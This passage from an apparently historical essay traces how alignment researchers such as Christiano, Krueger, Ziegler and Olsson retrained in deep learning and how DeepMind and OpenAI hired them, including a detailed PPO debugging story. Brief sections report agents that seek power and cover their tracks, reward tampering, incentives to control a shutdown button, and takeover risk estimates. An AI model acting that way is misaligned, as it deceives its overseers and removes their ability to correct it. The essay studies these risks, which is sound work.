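The early case gets slightly more than half the total weight, although it is only one-ninth as likely. The factor of ten was a rough guess about diminishing returns, and a factor of five would give the early case only about a third.

### MIRI's objection and Christiano's reply

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI. They believed people had to understand intelligence much more deeply first, and would be in serious trouble if they built AGI without that understanding.

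The objection was partly that training can produce a working system without showing people how it works. A neural network that learns to guess which mathematical statements are true must have some way of handling uncertainty about facts that follow logically from information it already has. Theorists did not understand this kind of uncertainty well, and training the network would not help them, because its method would be somewhere in its parameters. By contrast, the designer of a classical chess program can explain why it made a move, because it considers each move, assumes that the opponent will make the best reply, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. MIRI wanted an explanation of this kind for an advanced agent. Training selects a system because it does well on the training tasks, and a system with aims quite different from the intended ones might do equally well on them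 and behave differently elsewhere.

Christiano agreed with MIRI about much of the danger. He told AXRP that he and Yudkowsky would broadly agree that the task of getting a very powerful AI to just put a strawberry on a plate, without disastrous side effects, captures the core of the problem. He thought their biggest difference was that he cared more about competitiveness.

In 2016 he gave two replies to the claim that prosaic alignment was infeasible. First, the claim covers every method anyone might ever devise, so it needs a very strong argument, and he thought MIRI's was nowhere near rigorous enough. Second, if the claim was true, people would need to know, because they could not expect to catch up on alignment after building AGI and would have to coordinate to avoid building it in the dangerous way. He thought strong evidence that the problem was insoluble might be the only thing that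 would persuade AI researchers to coordinate.

*Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) lists further disagreements between Christiano and MIRI's researchers. Christiano expected many theoretical problems to be either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible, which is roughly what a theoretical computer scientist learns to expect. He also did not think the lack of solutions so far was much evidence of how hard the problems were. MIRI's researchers compared training to evolution, which produced humans who do not share its "goal" of reproduction. Christiano answered that if people tried, they could probably breed animals that were slightly smarter than humans and also friendly and docile.

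The second of his 2016 replies assumes that failure would be informative, but it might not be. Systems that are both aligned and competitive could be possible in principle but take so much longer to design and check that nobody builds them in time. Researchers would then fail for many small reasons and have no impossibility proof to show anyone else.

### Which premises held up

The first premise has held up best. In 2021 Christiano thought it more than 50% likely that the basic approach, optimising a system for tasks that require thought, would eventually reach human-level competence without a fundamentally new idea. His 2016 figure of 10% was a lower bound for a slightly different question, but he had clearly become more confident. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's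 systems in about a month had changed Christiano's view again. Christiano now gave superintelligence "maybe a 1/3 chance" of arriving within a year unless the industry slowed down.

People could disagree about whether the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, counts as a new idea. It appeared in 2017, after Christiano had made his argument. He treats improvements such as attention, the transformer's main ingredient, as multiplying the effect of better hardware, and on that view the premise easily holds. It would be less convincing to someone who considers the transformer a new idea about intelligence.

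The second premise combined a prediction about training with a worry about its results. Christiano had expected prosaic AGI to come mainly from reinforcement learning. Language models instead learn to predict text first, and developers then use reinforcement learning to turn them into agents. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers now train agents to get as much reward as they can. He added that it had long seemed possible in theory that such agents would seek power and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility". Three years after making his argument, he had told Bergal that seeing whether AIs became deceptive was the sort of evidence that might change his mind.

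RLHF supports the third premise, about starting early, because Christiano and his colleagues first tried it on game-playing agents and simulated robots, and it later worked on language models. But this is a single case, and Christiano calls the method very simple.

Whether anyone can align prosaic AGI remains unsettled. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Patel (2026) reported in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

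Christiano's risk estimates have moved some way towards MIRI's. In a 2019 interview, transcribed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he discussed a risk of about 10% from misalignment, which he said was lower than the estimate of anyone at MIRI. That figure covered only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want, but the AI isn't even trying to do so. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. Two months later he told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The definitions differ, but the later figures cover much shorter periods. MIRI's pessimism looks more reasonable than it did in 2016, even though its researchers had expected progress to require the kind of understanding that nobody yet has.

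### David Krueger's afternoon course

Christiano reasoned his way to deep learning after years of thinking about AI, whereas David Krueger says he decided in an afternoon. Krueger entered Reed College in Oregon as an undergraduate in 2007 and studied mathematics. An admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom he met soon after arriving, convinced him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. Reed had no computer science department at the time, but Krueger took the few courses related to AI. He concluded that machine learning was basically statistics and that nobody knew how to build a real artificial intelligence.

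In the summer of 2009, during a neuroscience programme in Houston, he heard a five-minute lecture on neural networks. He liked the idea, but the lecturer finished by saying that the networks did not work. In late 2012 he was thinking of applying to graduate school in one of about seven subjects, including economics and philosophy, and started an online course on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet. AlexNet's results impressed him, as did a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text was mostly incoherent but included plausible invented words. He had assumed that human-level AI was about a century away, and now thought it might be a couple of decades. In 2013 he started a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal, where he found that most of his colleagues had hardly thought about the danger.

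Krueger already believed that AI might replace humanity. He worried more about competition than about machines that would inevitably seek power. He thought competition had produced climate change and nuclear weapons, though nobody wanted them, and might lead people to hand control to AI bit by bit. He also thought people might recklessly build power-seeking systems. Hinton's course made the danger seem near and helped him see which subject to study. He therefore fits the definition of a retrained researcher, though learning about the technology contributed to his concern.

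All this is Krueger's own recollection. He has also reproduced an email in which he told his research group that he agreed more with the "alarmists" than with their critics. He wrote it after the January 2015 open letter on AI, so it proves that he was worried by then, but not that he already was when he applied to Montreal.

Krueger says that, as far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely because he feared human extinction. In a footnote, he says he thought he was the first until he learned that Owain Evans, who had supervised him as an intern, had done so a couple of years earlier.

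DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is the most obvious challenge to this, because he called AI his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview on *Less Wrong*. But he had been working on AI since long before then, and the interview doesn't show that he entered the field out of worry. Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to bring about superintelligence, and turned to its dangers afterwards.

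Christiano is harder to dismiss, because by his own account he was thinking about AI in 2010, and he published on alignment as a student. But he was a theoretical computer scientist until about 2017. Leike became interested in about the same year as Krueger's course. Some of MIRI's early researchers had also joined out of fear, though few academics would have counted their work as AI research. Krueger's ranking therefore depends on what counts as the field, and on people's private motives, which they may never have written down. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that he was among the first people to take up deep learning for this reason.

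### Philosophy, statistics and logic

Evans studied philosophy and mathematics and earned a doctorate in philosophy at MIT. His 2015 thesis was about computer models that infer what people want from what they do, including people who make mistakes. A philosopher could take up that subject without thinking about AI, but it is also close to the problem of specifying an objective. He co-authored a machine learning conference paper on inferring social goals in 2009, which is consistent with Krueger's claim that Evans came first, though the paper doesn't show why he was working on the subject. Evans went to FHI, and his later work included experiments with deep reinforcement learning. Since FHI was a research institute and not an AI lab, he meets the last condition for a retrained researcher only loosely.

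Victoria Krakovna's case has the clearest dates, which show without relying on her memory that her concern about existential risk came before her job. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks, in 2014, while a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. She finished a thesis on interpretable models, "from Bayesian networks to neural networks", in 2016 and joined DeepMind's safety researchers the same year. She had less to learn than Christiano, because statistics and machine learning share much of their mathematics.

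Jacob Steinhardt studied mathematics at MIT and then took a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford, so he learned the subject as an ordinary graduate student. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and his thesis was about learning from data that an adversary has partly corrupted, a standard topic in reliability research. He later spent time at OpenAI before becoming a professor at Berkeley. In 2015 he had also published an essay on the long-term dangers of AI and how they related to short-term ones. The essay shows that he held both interests well before he finished his doctorate, though not which came first. Without it, his technical papers would count as evidence for the convergence account.

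Ramana Kumar was a logician at Cambridge, where he worked on software verification, including a compiler with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. In 2015 he and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI published a paper on software that replaces itself. Suppose that an agent installs a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. If the new version will also act on proofs, the agent has to trust that whatever its logic proves is true. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logic strong enough for such proofs cannot prove even its own consistency. Kumar and Fallenstein obtained a limited form of this trust inside a proof checker by assuming that certain very large infinite sets exist.

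By 2019 Kumar was at DeepMind, where he wrote with Everitt, Hutter and Krakovna about agents that tamper with their rewards. His paper with Fallenstein shows that he knew MIRI's arguments before he joined the lab, though he may have found the logic interesting for its own sake. His work on verification, which he began before he worked with MIRI, was also research on reliability.

Jacob Hilton made the largest change of subject. His doctorate at Leeds was in combinatorial set theory, which has almost nothing to do with neural networks. He worked as a trader before joining OpenAI, where his research included RLHF. His thesis and papers document the change of field well, but they don't show when he became concerned about AI, so calling him a retrained researcher based on his publications alone would be a guess.

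### The thin evidence on economics

No economist's move into the field is as well documented. Nicholas Joseph, who worked at OpenAI and then led the initial training of Anthropic's models, has said that he originally planned to go into economics. That is much weaker evidence than a degree, because it does not show that he had trained as an economist. The initial training of a model is also mainly work on its capabilities. Krueger considered economics too, but only as one of several subjects he might have studied.

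Economic ideas had more influence than economists did. Christiano's demand that aligned AI be competitive, for instance, is an argument about incentives. In 2021 he recommended that new alignment researchers understand machine learning reasonably deeply and have a broader but shallower background in several other fields, including economics.

### Theorists who did not move

MIRI's researchers had followed the same arguments as Christiano, and several of them had the mathematics to learn deep learning. Most of those who stayed did not think that experiments on trained networks would provide the understanding they wanted. A later essay from their side of the debate, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, gave further reasons for avoiding the labs in particular. It argued that most research that helps people direct an AI probably also helps them make it more capable,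 and that a real science of AI would probably increase its power long before it solved alignment. It also argued that probably no large organisation could reliably tell real solutions from fake ones while the science was immature. If these claims are right, a worried researcher who joined a lab might bring the danger closer and have no way to know whether the safety work was succeeding.

That is nearly the opposite of what Christiano told Open Philanthropy in 2015. In 2021 he still thought that the benefits outweighed the harm in his own case. He said that even if he worked full-time on speeding up AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of alignment research. This argument is weaker for a group that is unusually good at predicting what will work. One participant in the discussion pointed out that if alignment researchers were right about AI when most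 of the field was wrong, they might also speed it up more than expected for a group their size.

Other theorists kept working without sharing MIRI's pessimism about machine learning. Vanessa Kosoy studies agents mathematically, including the irreversible mistakes, or "traps", that Leike and his colleagues had to exclude by assumption. Christiano did not expect to apply her algorithms directly, partly because they would need a reward function that nobody knew how to supply. He hoped that solving well-defined problems like hers would still teach people something useful, and rated this work below research he thought more directly applicable, "though not by a huge factor".

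He was less enthusiastic about the causal diagrams that Everitt and others used to find an agent's incentives. He thought most systems that people want to deploy will have some troubling incentive, so a method that detects incentives will not rule out many designs. The diagrams might also miss important cases. If one program predicts the world and a second chooses its actions to improve those predictions, together they have an incentive to manipulate the world, which is not easy to represent in the diagrams.

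A researcher on the causal project agreed in the same discussion that removing every such incentive was infeasible. But the researcher said theorists might be able to take a particular variable, such as a shutdown button, and prove either how to remove the agent's incentive to control it or why nobody could. An impossibility proof, the researcher argued, could justify moving money and people to approaches based on learning. The researcher also conceded that the group had not done much on safety itself in the past year, partly because its projects had to fit into people's PhDs.

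## How they learned deep learning

The theorists who moved to the labs needed to know how to write a program that learns and how to work out why one isn't learning, which proofs had not taught them. David Krueger took the slowest route, a master's degree that he began in Montreal in 2013. Christiano learned partly in graduate school, where he found the final projects for his classes especially valuable, and partly alone. In 2021 he recalled that he had spent three to six months teaching himself, which he thought had been useful "despite being a bit of a digression". He advised newcomers to replicate published papers and add small contributions of their own.

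Other people learned while earning a salary. Catherine Olsson left a doctorate in computational neuroscience after three years and joined OpenAI in 2016 as a software engineer. She built computer-game environments in which other people trained agents, so she learned which algorithms ran fast or slowly without having to implement them. She then moved to Google Brain, where she had to learn TensorFlow, Google's neural network library. Learning on the job depends on finding an employer who will hire someone for their other skills. Olsson told this story to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming?* and said that luck had played a huge part, because OpenAI happened to need people like her in the year she left her doctorate.

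Daniel Ziegler, whom Wiblin and Harris interviewed alongside Olsson, took the fastest route. He prepared for an OpenAI job interview in about six weeks in early 2018 and has described those weeks in unusual detail.

### Ziegler's six weeks

As an undergraduate at MIT, Ziegler studied computer science and did research in formal verification, helping to prove that a file system would never lose its users' data. He said he came to AI safety "through effective altruism". Near the end of his degree, he wanted a career that would make a difference, and he had gradually become convinced that AI might soon change the world enormously.

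He started a PhD in machine learning at Stanford with almost no experience of the subject, and took leave after two weeks. He had a lot to catch up on and no research idea that he thought would matter much. A medical scare, which turned out to be a false alarm, also made him reconsider. He had always liked building software, so he decided to apply for engineering jobs at OpenAI and MIRI.

Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, sent Ziegler a list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning, compiled by Josh Achiam of the same team, and advised him to read them and implement some. Ziegler worked through the list with a housemate, reading one or two papers a day. They got through 20 to 30, according to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide that Olsson wrote to accompany the interview. They spent about an hour and a half reading each paper and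 half an hour discussing it, or 40 to 60 hours in total. Most of their effort went into code. The papers would have taken at most a quarter of six 40-hour weeks, and they sometimes worked 12 hours a day.

They implemented DQN, two of its extensions and three policy-gradient methods. Whereas DQN estimates the value of each action, a typical policy-gradient method trains a network to give each action a probability, and raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. One of the three was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which limits how far a single update can change those probabilities. For each algorithm, Ziegler and his housemate followed roughly the same procedure:

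1. Write a first version and run it on a very easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart.
2. Move on to harder tasks, up to Atari games such as *Breakout*.
3. Look for bugs by rereading the code and measuring what the agent does, instead of only adjusting the settings.
4. To match the best results, compare the program with OpenAI Baselines, the lab's public implementations of the same algorithms.

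They spent two to ten days on each algorithm, often working on one while experiments with another ran. Sometimes they stopped when a program more or less worked. They took only PPO as far as the last step.

### Why the mistakes are hard to see

A proof checker used in formal verification rejects a proof if a single step is wrong, but a faulty learning program often runs without an error message and still learns something, though less than it should. Olsson explained that a programmer can normally step through a program to find the line where a number goes wrong. In machine learning there may be no such line, because the number results from the whole course of training. Ziegler said he could not test this kind of code as he would other software. The best he could do was keep it easy to read and collect plenty of measurements.

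Ziegler and his housemate took a week to find one bug in PPO, which involved entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices. For two actions with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the entropy is −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂). It is 0.69 if the agent picks each action half the time, 0.33 if it picks one of them 90% of the time, and zero if it always picks the same one. An agent that settles on one action too early stops learning about the others, so programmers often add a bonus for entropy. Ziegler's agent had this bonus but kept settling too early. He and his housemate turned the bonus up as far as it would go, and when nothing changed, they knew the bonus was broken.

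The cause was a TensorFlow function that calculates cross-entropy, a comparison between two sets of probabilities, *q* and *p*. If both sets are the agent's own probabilities, the cross-entropy equals the entropy, so the function gives the right value. But training also needs the slope, meaning how much the value changes when the network raises its score for an action. The version of the function that Ziegler used calculated the slope for *p* and treated *q* as fixed:

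```
value = −(q₁ ln p₁ + q₂ ln p₂)
slope = p₁ − q₁       (for the score of action 1)
```

When *q* and *p* are the same, the slope is always zero. For an agent that chooses the first action 90% of the time, the function returns the correct entropy of 0.33, so checking only the value would not reveal the error. But it returns a slope of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, while the true slope is about −0.2, which would push the agent towards a more even choice. This would explain why a bigger bonus did nothing, since any multiple of zero is zero.

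A program can also perform badly without containing a bug. Ziegler's version of PPO scored well below OpenAI Baselines on Atari games until he copied how Baselines prepared the images. Baselines converted them to greyscale, merged pairs of successive frames by keeping the brighter value of each pixel, and showed the network four merged images from different moments, since a single image of *Breakout* does not show which way the ball is moving. These details made more difference than fixing some of the actual bugs. Even after more than a week of work, the program did not quite match Baselines.

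Reproducing a paper teaches things the paper leaves out. Olsson learned more from reading other people's code line by line, and asking why they had made each choice, than from the papers themselves. Ziegler thought his choice of papers hardly mattered, because the useful skill was turning an abstract idea into a working program. The only mathematics he needed each day was basic probability, linear algebra and enough calculus to understand a gradient. Christiano or Leike would already have known all of that, so most of what a theorist had to learn was probably debugging.

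Ziegler admitted that his knowledge was still "pretty shaky" after six weeks and that he had glossed over some of the basics in his interviews. He wished he had spent a little more time on the fundamentals.

### The choice between MIRI and OpenAI

Both organisations offered Ziegler a job. He found MIRI's search for a formal theory of agents appealing, but he preferred ideas he could test immediately, using techniques he thought developers were more likely to apply in the next couple of decades. He joined OpenAI's safety team in May 2018.

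His application to MIRI is better evidence of his motives than his six weeks of study, because a person who only wanted to work in deep learning would have had little reason to apply to a nonprofit best known for mathematics. He also gave the interview within months of these events, whereas Leike and Krueger were recalling events from years before. The order of events fits the definition of a retrained researcher. The one doubt is whether his concern fits it too, because he told Wiblin and Harris that he feared people would deploy powerful systems without knowing how to specify what the systems should do, but did not mention extinction.

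Ziegler's speed is a poor guide to how long most people would need. 80,000 Hours wanted listeners to copy him and had chosen someone who succeeded. He acknowledged that few people had tried the same thing, and that he had been able to afford a couple of months without a job. He also had a housemate to work with and advice from the leader of the team he hoped to join. Some good software engineers who did trials with that team found machine learning too frustrating and gave it up, and one of them went to MIRI. Ryan Carey, a researcher at FHI who advised people on such moves, thought a beginner would normally need one to six weeks of full-time work to replicate a single paper, according to Bye's *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*.

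### Olsson's guide and MIRI's grants

Olsson's guide turned Ziegler's experience into a plan. She estimated that learning to implement and debug these algorithms takes at least 200 hours of focused work, which is five weeks full-time or 20 weeks at ten hours a week. She assumed that readers could already pass a programming interview at Google. She advised them to take a basic course, then choose a subfield that interests a particular lab, read a few dozen of its main papers and reimplement a few algorithms. She also suggested sending their plan to the team they wanted to join, which could tell them what to leave out, and said they did not need to focus on safety at this stage.

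She warned Wiblin and Harris's listeners against long reading lists. A goal such as "learn reinforcement learning" has no clear end, but someone trying to make DQN play Atari games can tell whether they have succeeded. Carey gave similar advice, and thought six months of replicating papers was much more often the right choice than six months of mathematics.

People with jobs also needed money to live on while they studied. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* records a $150,000 grant to MIRI in June 2018, which Open Philanthropy had recommended. MIRI would use it to pay programmers and other technical people to leave their jobs and retrain for three to six months each. MIRI was a centre of mathematical theory, but it was also recruiting software engineers for its new projects. It took no formal applications for the programme, and Buck Shlegeris,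 one of its researchers, selected the candidates (MIRI 2018).

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that it spent $54,000 on two of these grants that year, an average of $27,000. If they lasted four and a half months on average, midway between three and six, the stipend was $6,000 a month. As an illustration, here is how many people the whole sum could have supported at that rate:

```
$150,000 ÷ $6,000        =  25 months of study
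at 3 months each:  25 ÷ 3  ≈  8 people
at 6 months each:  25 ÷ 6  ≈  4 people
```

The answer depends heavily on how long the grants are assumed to have lasted. If both covered only three months, the stipend was $9,000 a month, and the money would have supported two to five people. MIRI's spending on interns falls between these rates. Nine interns stayed an average of two and a half months and cost about $170,000, or roughly $7,600 a month each.

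MIRI later made a third grant. The first two people to finish the programme each replicated several deep reinforcement learning papers. One found a job in AI safety, and the other went into data science. Carroll Wainwright, one of the 2018 recipients, became a research scientist at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and later worked at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), on which Wainwright was a primary author, introduced InstructGPT, a set of language models that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wainwright's career is a good result for a small programme, though it might have gone the same way without the grant.

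These grants are better evidence of motive than most funding records. Open Philanthropy described the intended recipients as people considering changing careers to work on risks from advanced AI, and MIRI looked for people who were already mostly sure they wanted to make the change. The programme was therefore a small example of the kind of recruitment that the recruitment account requires, though its graduates were free to work elsewhere.

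### Brockman and Brown

Other people retrained in the same years and gave different reasons. Tom Brown had spent eight years building web startups when he decided in 2015 to move into AI. He set aside three months and joined South Park Commons, a community for people starting new careers. He took online courses, including Stanford's on image recognition, and read papers with other members. After six months of focused work, he had a job at OpenAI. In *How I made the switch to AI research*, Brown says he wanted to help with AI research and does not mention any danger from it.

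Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI but worked there for three years without learning machine learning properly. In 2017 he tried to train a network to play the computer game *Dota 2* by imitating people. In *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, he recounts that he kept finding small bugs that had been corrupting his results, and that he sometimes could not tell which version of his code had produced a result. After a colleague got better results without Brockman's code, Brockman gave up machine learning on that project.

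In November 2018 he tried again and spent three months on a chatbot. He made his breakthrough when he grew impatient with how slowly an existing language model wrote long messages. To make it store and reuse calculations, he had to change code throughout the model, and by the end he understood how it all fitted together. He wrote that he had persisted because he did not want to be limited to understanding one part of his projects.

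Brockman and Brown may have worried about extinction even though they didn't mention it. Brockman had helped to found a company whose stated purpose was to make AI beneficial, and Brown was writing for a community whose other members were entering fields as different as software sales and nuclear fusion. But curiosity and ambition are enough to explain what they did. They studied for about as long as Christiano, struggled with much the same kind of bug as Ziegler, and worked at the same lab as both. So we can't tell whether someone feared extinction just because they retrained and then joined OpenAI.

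Brown, Christiano and Leike all co-wrote the 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, but only Christiano and Leike have left clear evidence that concern about AI came first. Being listed as an author on an alignment paper is therefore not enough to put someone in the same group as them.

### MATS and ARENA

By 2026 two programmes offered organised versions of the training Ziegler had arranged for himself. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the technical skills. Its fourth programme lasted four weeks and had 33 in-person participants. Ten had worked for more than four years as software engineers at top companies, and four had a doctorate or an equivalent qualification. Most felt that they had met the course's demanding learning goals, which is encouraging, though students' opinions of their own progress are weaker evidence than a working implementation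 of PPO.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for a project of about ten to twelve weeks. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* reports 120 and 100. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the 2026 programme and about 120, or roughly one in 18, received offers. MATS still welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential.

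The costs have changed too. In the 2018 guide, Olsson told beginners that a laptop was enough for simple problems and that they could buy a graphics processor or rent one online for larger ones. For autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing.

*MATS fellow selection* also casts some doubt on the use of coding tests to choose people. Over three rounds of admissions, applicants' scores on a standard test helped to predict who got in, but had almost no relation to how their mentors later rated them. Programming skill may still matter. Mentors rated only the people admitted, and because selection favoured high scores, those people probably differed less in skill than the applicants did.

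MATS reported in 2026 that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. Its website later gave a figure of 75% for everyone who finished before 2026, this time for work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The second figure includes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find such work, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that results are getting worse. A 2025 survey of alumni can't settle the question because, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, its 123 respondents chose to take part and were disproportionately successful or still involved with the programme.

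The figures also depend on what counts as safety work. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni classified their jobs as AI capabilities work. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the initial training of language models, and one of these two described the job as "Alignment and pretraining".

In MATS's admissions data, references from AI safety organisations predicted selection more strongly than any other type of reference. Many successful applicants therefore probably already had links with the field, and may have applied because they cared about safety. But MATS doesn't require previous experience in AI safety, and the chance to work with a mentor from Anthropic or OpenAI would also attract someone who mainly wanted a job there.

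## How labs came to hire them

In 2017 few organisations outside universities were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy (2017) looked for ones that also employed top researchers and advanced the state of the art, and thought DeepMind and OpenAI fitted best. The only other candidate it mentioned was Vicarious, a company it knew too little about to be confident. A retrained theorist who wanted to work on alignment inside a project that might build AGI therefore had about two places to apply, and needed someone there to want an alignment team.

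### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg wanted to hire an alignment theorist before most of the people who later applied had heard of the alignment problem. He was a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and decided that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, this forecast led him to return to university, and he began a PhD in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2003. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), the thesis he completed under Hutter, won a $10,000 prize associated with the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known. He met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the next year.

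In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. He put the chance that it would cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and thought nobody had a good estimate. When the interviewer asked whether people should work out how to make AI safe before building it, Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody knew how a human-level AI would work. He said theory could settle some questions, but abstract analysis would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of the system. Several years later, Leike and Christiano gave similar reasons for turning to experiments.

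Legg also said that culture was the main obstacle to work on AI risk, and that more money alone would not help much. He expected serious study of AGI's dangers to remain on the fringe until researchers thought they might live to see human-level AI.

At DeepMind, Legg could choose colleagues who already took the possibility of AGI seriously. He told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it might pose, to see how they reacted. Many people found the subject "completely bonkers", and he wanted to know whether applicants were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. This tested open-mindedness more than agreement, so an applicant who calmly judged the danger to be small might have done well, while one who laughed probably did worse. By 2023 about 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's staff, belonged to an internal group Legg had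 started for people interested in AGI.

Talking to Legg could also create the concern. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him had led her to worry about her children's future. Someone surveying the staff later might count a person like her as having arrived worried, even though the worry came from the employer.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. According to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, Google agreed as part of the deal to set up a board to review AI safety and ethics. This suggests that DeepMind's founders cared enough about the subject to negotiate over it, though the board was meant to review work, not do research. Legg led the technical team himself.

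### How Leike got the job

Leike told Wiblin and Harris that all three DeepMind founders had interviewed him. He called his case "somewhat atypical", because DeepMind was still building up its technical safety team, which was very small. Applicants usually also took a quiz on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning. The founders' involvement suggests they thought it mattered who joined this team, though Leike did not say what they asked him.

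Legg had another reason to be interested in Leike, since both did their doctorates under Hutter. Everitt came to DeepMind from the same research group, and TIME reports that Legg recruited Hutter himself in 2019. Legg would have ended up with much the same team whether he hired people because he knew their field or because they shared his fears. Both reasons applied to Leike, so we can't tell from his case which mattered more.

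By March 2018 Leike was himself recruiting. He said the team would love to hire more people with a PhD in machine learning or equivalent experience, but too few of them were also excited about safety. He thought people were so much scarcer than money that he wouldn't worry about raising more funds.

DeepMind could fill the gap by hiring people worried about AI who had learned machine learning, or it could get machine learning researchers interested in safety. Leike encouraged both. He told the first group to get proper research training, because people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed. He also thought they worried too much about working on AI's capabilities while they learned. He told people who could already do machine learning research that they had all the skills they needed, since AI and AI safety were "not like two different things". His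 complaint suggests that not many of this second group applied, though if they had, DeepMind's team would have fitted the convergence account quite well.

### The founders of OpenAI and Dario Amodei

OpenAI's founders put more emphasis on who would benefit from AI. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said how he understood the name "OpenAI", which he had not chosen. He thought Elon Musk had been looking ahead to a time when someone had built an AGI that was not wildly unsafe, and wanted everyone to benefit from it.

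Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original account of the risks, which stressed distributing AI broadly. The funder thought broad distribution might help, but that it might also be important to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017, OpenAI had made newer statements that allowed for this, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It judged that OpenAI's leaders shared its concern about the potential risks of advanced AI.

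Amodei told Wiblin that most people at OpenAI thought safety was worth thinking about, but that many doubted anyone could do concrete work on it yet. He was trying to change their minds with *Concrete Problems* and the paper he had just written with Christiano, Leike and others on learning from human preferences. Some colleagues were persuaded, but others replied that this work was machine learning research and that they could not see its connection to AGI.

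Amodei had joined around July 2016 and did much of the work to build the safety team. He had a doctorate in physics and had studied the brain because he wanted to understand intelligence. When AI began to work better than it had at the start of his PhD, he decided he could learn more by building parts of an intelligent system. He moved into speech recognition at Baidu and then Google. There he noticed that a network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could transcribe Americans perfectly but do terribly with British or Indian accents. He did not want engineers to put systems that failed so unpredictably into cars or drones, a concern typical of reliability research.

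But he had also followed the AI safety community for some time, and thought its discussions were too abstract to act on. He accepted that an AGI could destroy humanity if it was powerful enough and people handled safety badly enough. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely outcome, and said there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue. So both accounts partly fit the person who led OpenAI's early hiring for alignment, and he did not say which concern came first.

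### What Amodei looked for

Amodei told Wiblin that applicants needed to be very strong in machine learning and deeply interested in safety. OpenAI would not lower its machine learning standards for someone who wanted to work on safety. He wanted people with a broad view of where AI was going and of how to build machines that do what humans want; thinking that self-driving cars shouldn't crash was not enough. An applicant's view could be completely different from his and did not have to involve AGI.

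This is unusually direct evidence about selection because he described the requirement while he was hiring. A reliability researcher with no interest in the longer term would have been a poor fit, but someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still have met the requirement.

Amodei thought plenty of people in AI cared about safety in this sense, but that the field was short of machine learning talent. Eight months later, Leike complained of a shortage of people who had both. The two views are compatible, since many people may care about safety while few of them are also good at machine learning. But if Amodei was right, a worried theorist could help most by getting good at machine learning, whereas Leike's complaint left more room for persuading people who were already good at it to care about safety.

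Amodei recommended that young students do a PhD in machine learning. He named Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge, Oxford and Montreal, and said OpenAI hired many people from PhD programmes because it knew the relevant professors. OpenAI had also hired people from neuroscience, mathematics and physics. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with him, had gone straight to Google without attending college, but Amodei warned that people without the usual qualifications had to show even more ability. He also wanted theorists who thought machine learning could not be made safe to learn it, so that they understood the approach they were rejecting.

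In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), Amodei gave another reason to care who did the research. The blogger had asked why safety needed altruists, since companies also want their systems to work. Amodei replied that research on safety and on understanding neural networks pays off more in the long run than in the short run, so companies will tend to do too little of it. He added that there were more promising research directions than researchers, so what people studied depended heavily on what interested them. By this argument, hiring someone concerned about the long term could change which experiments a lab ran.

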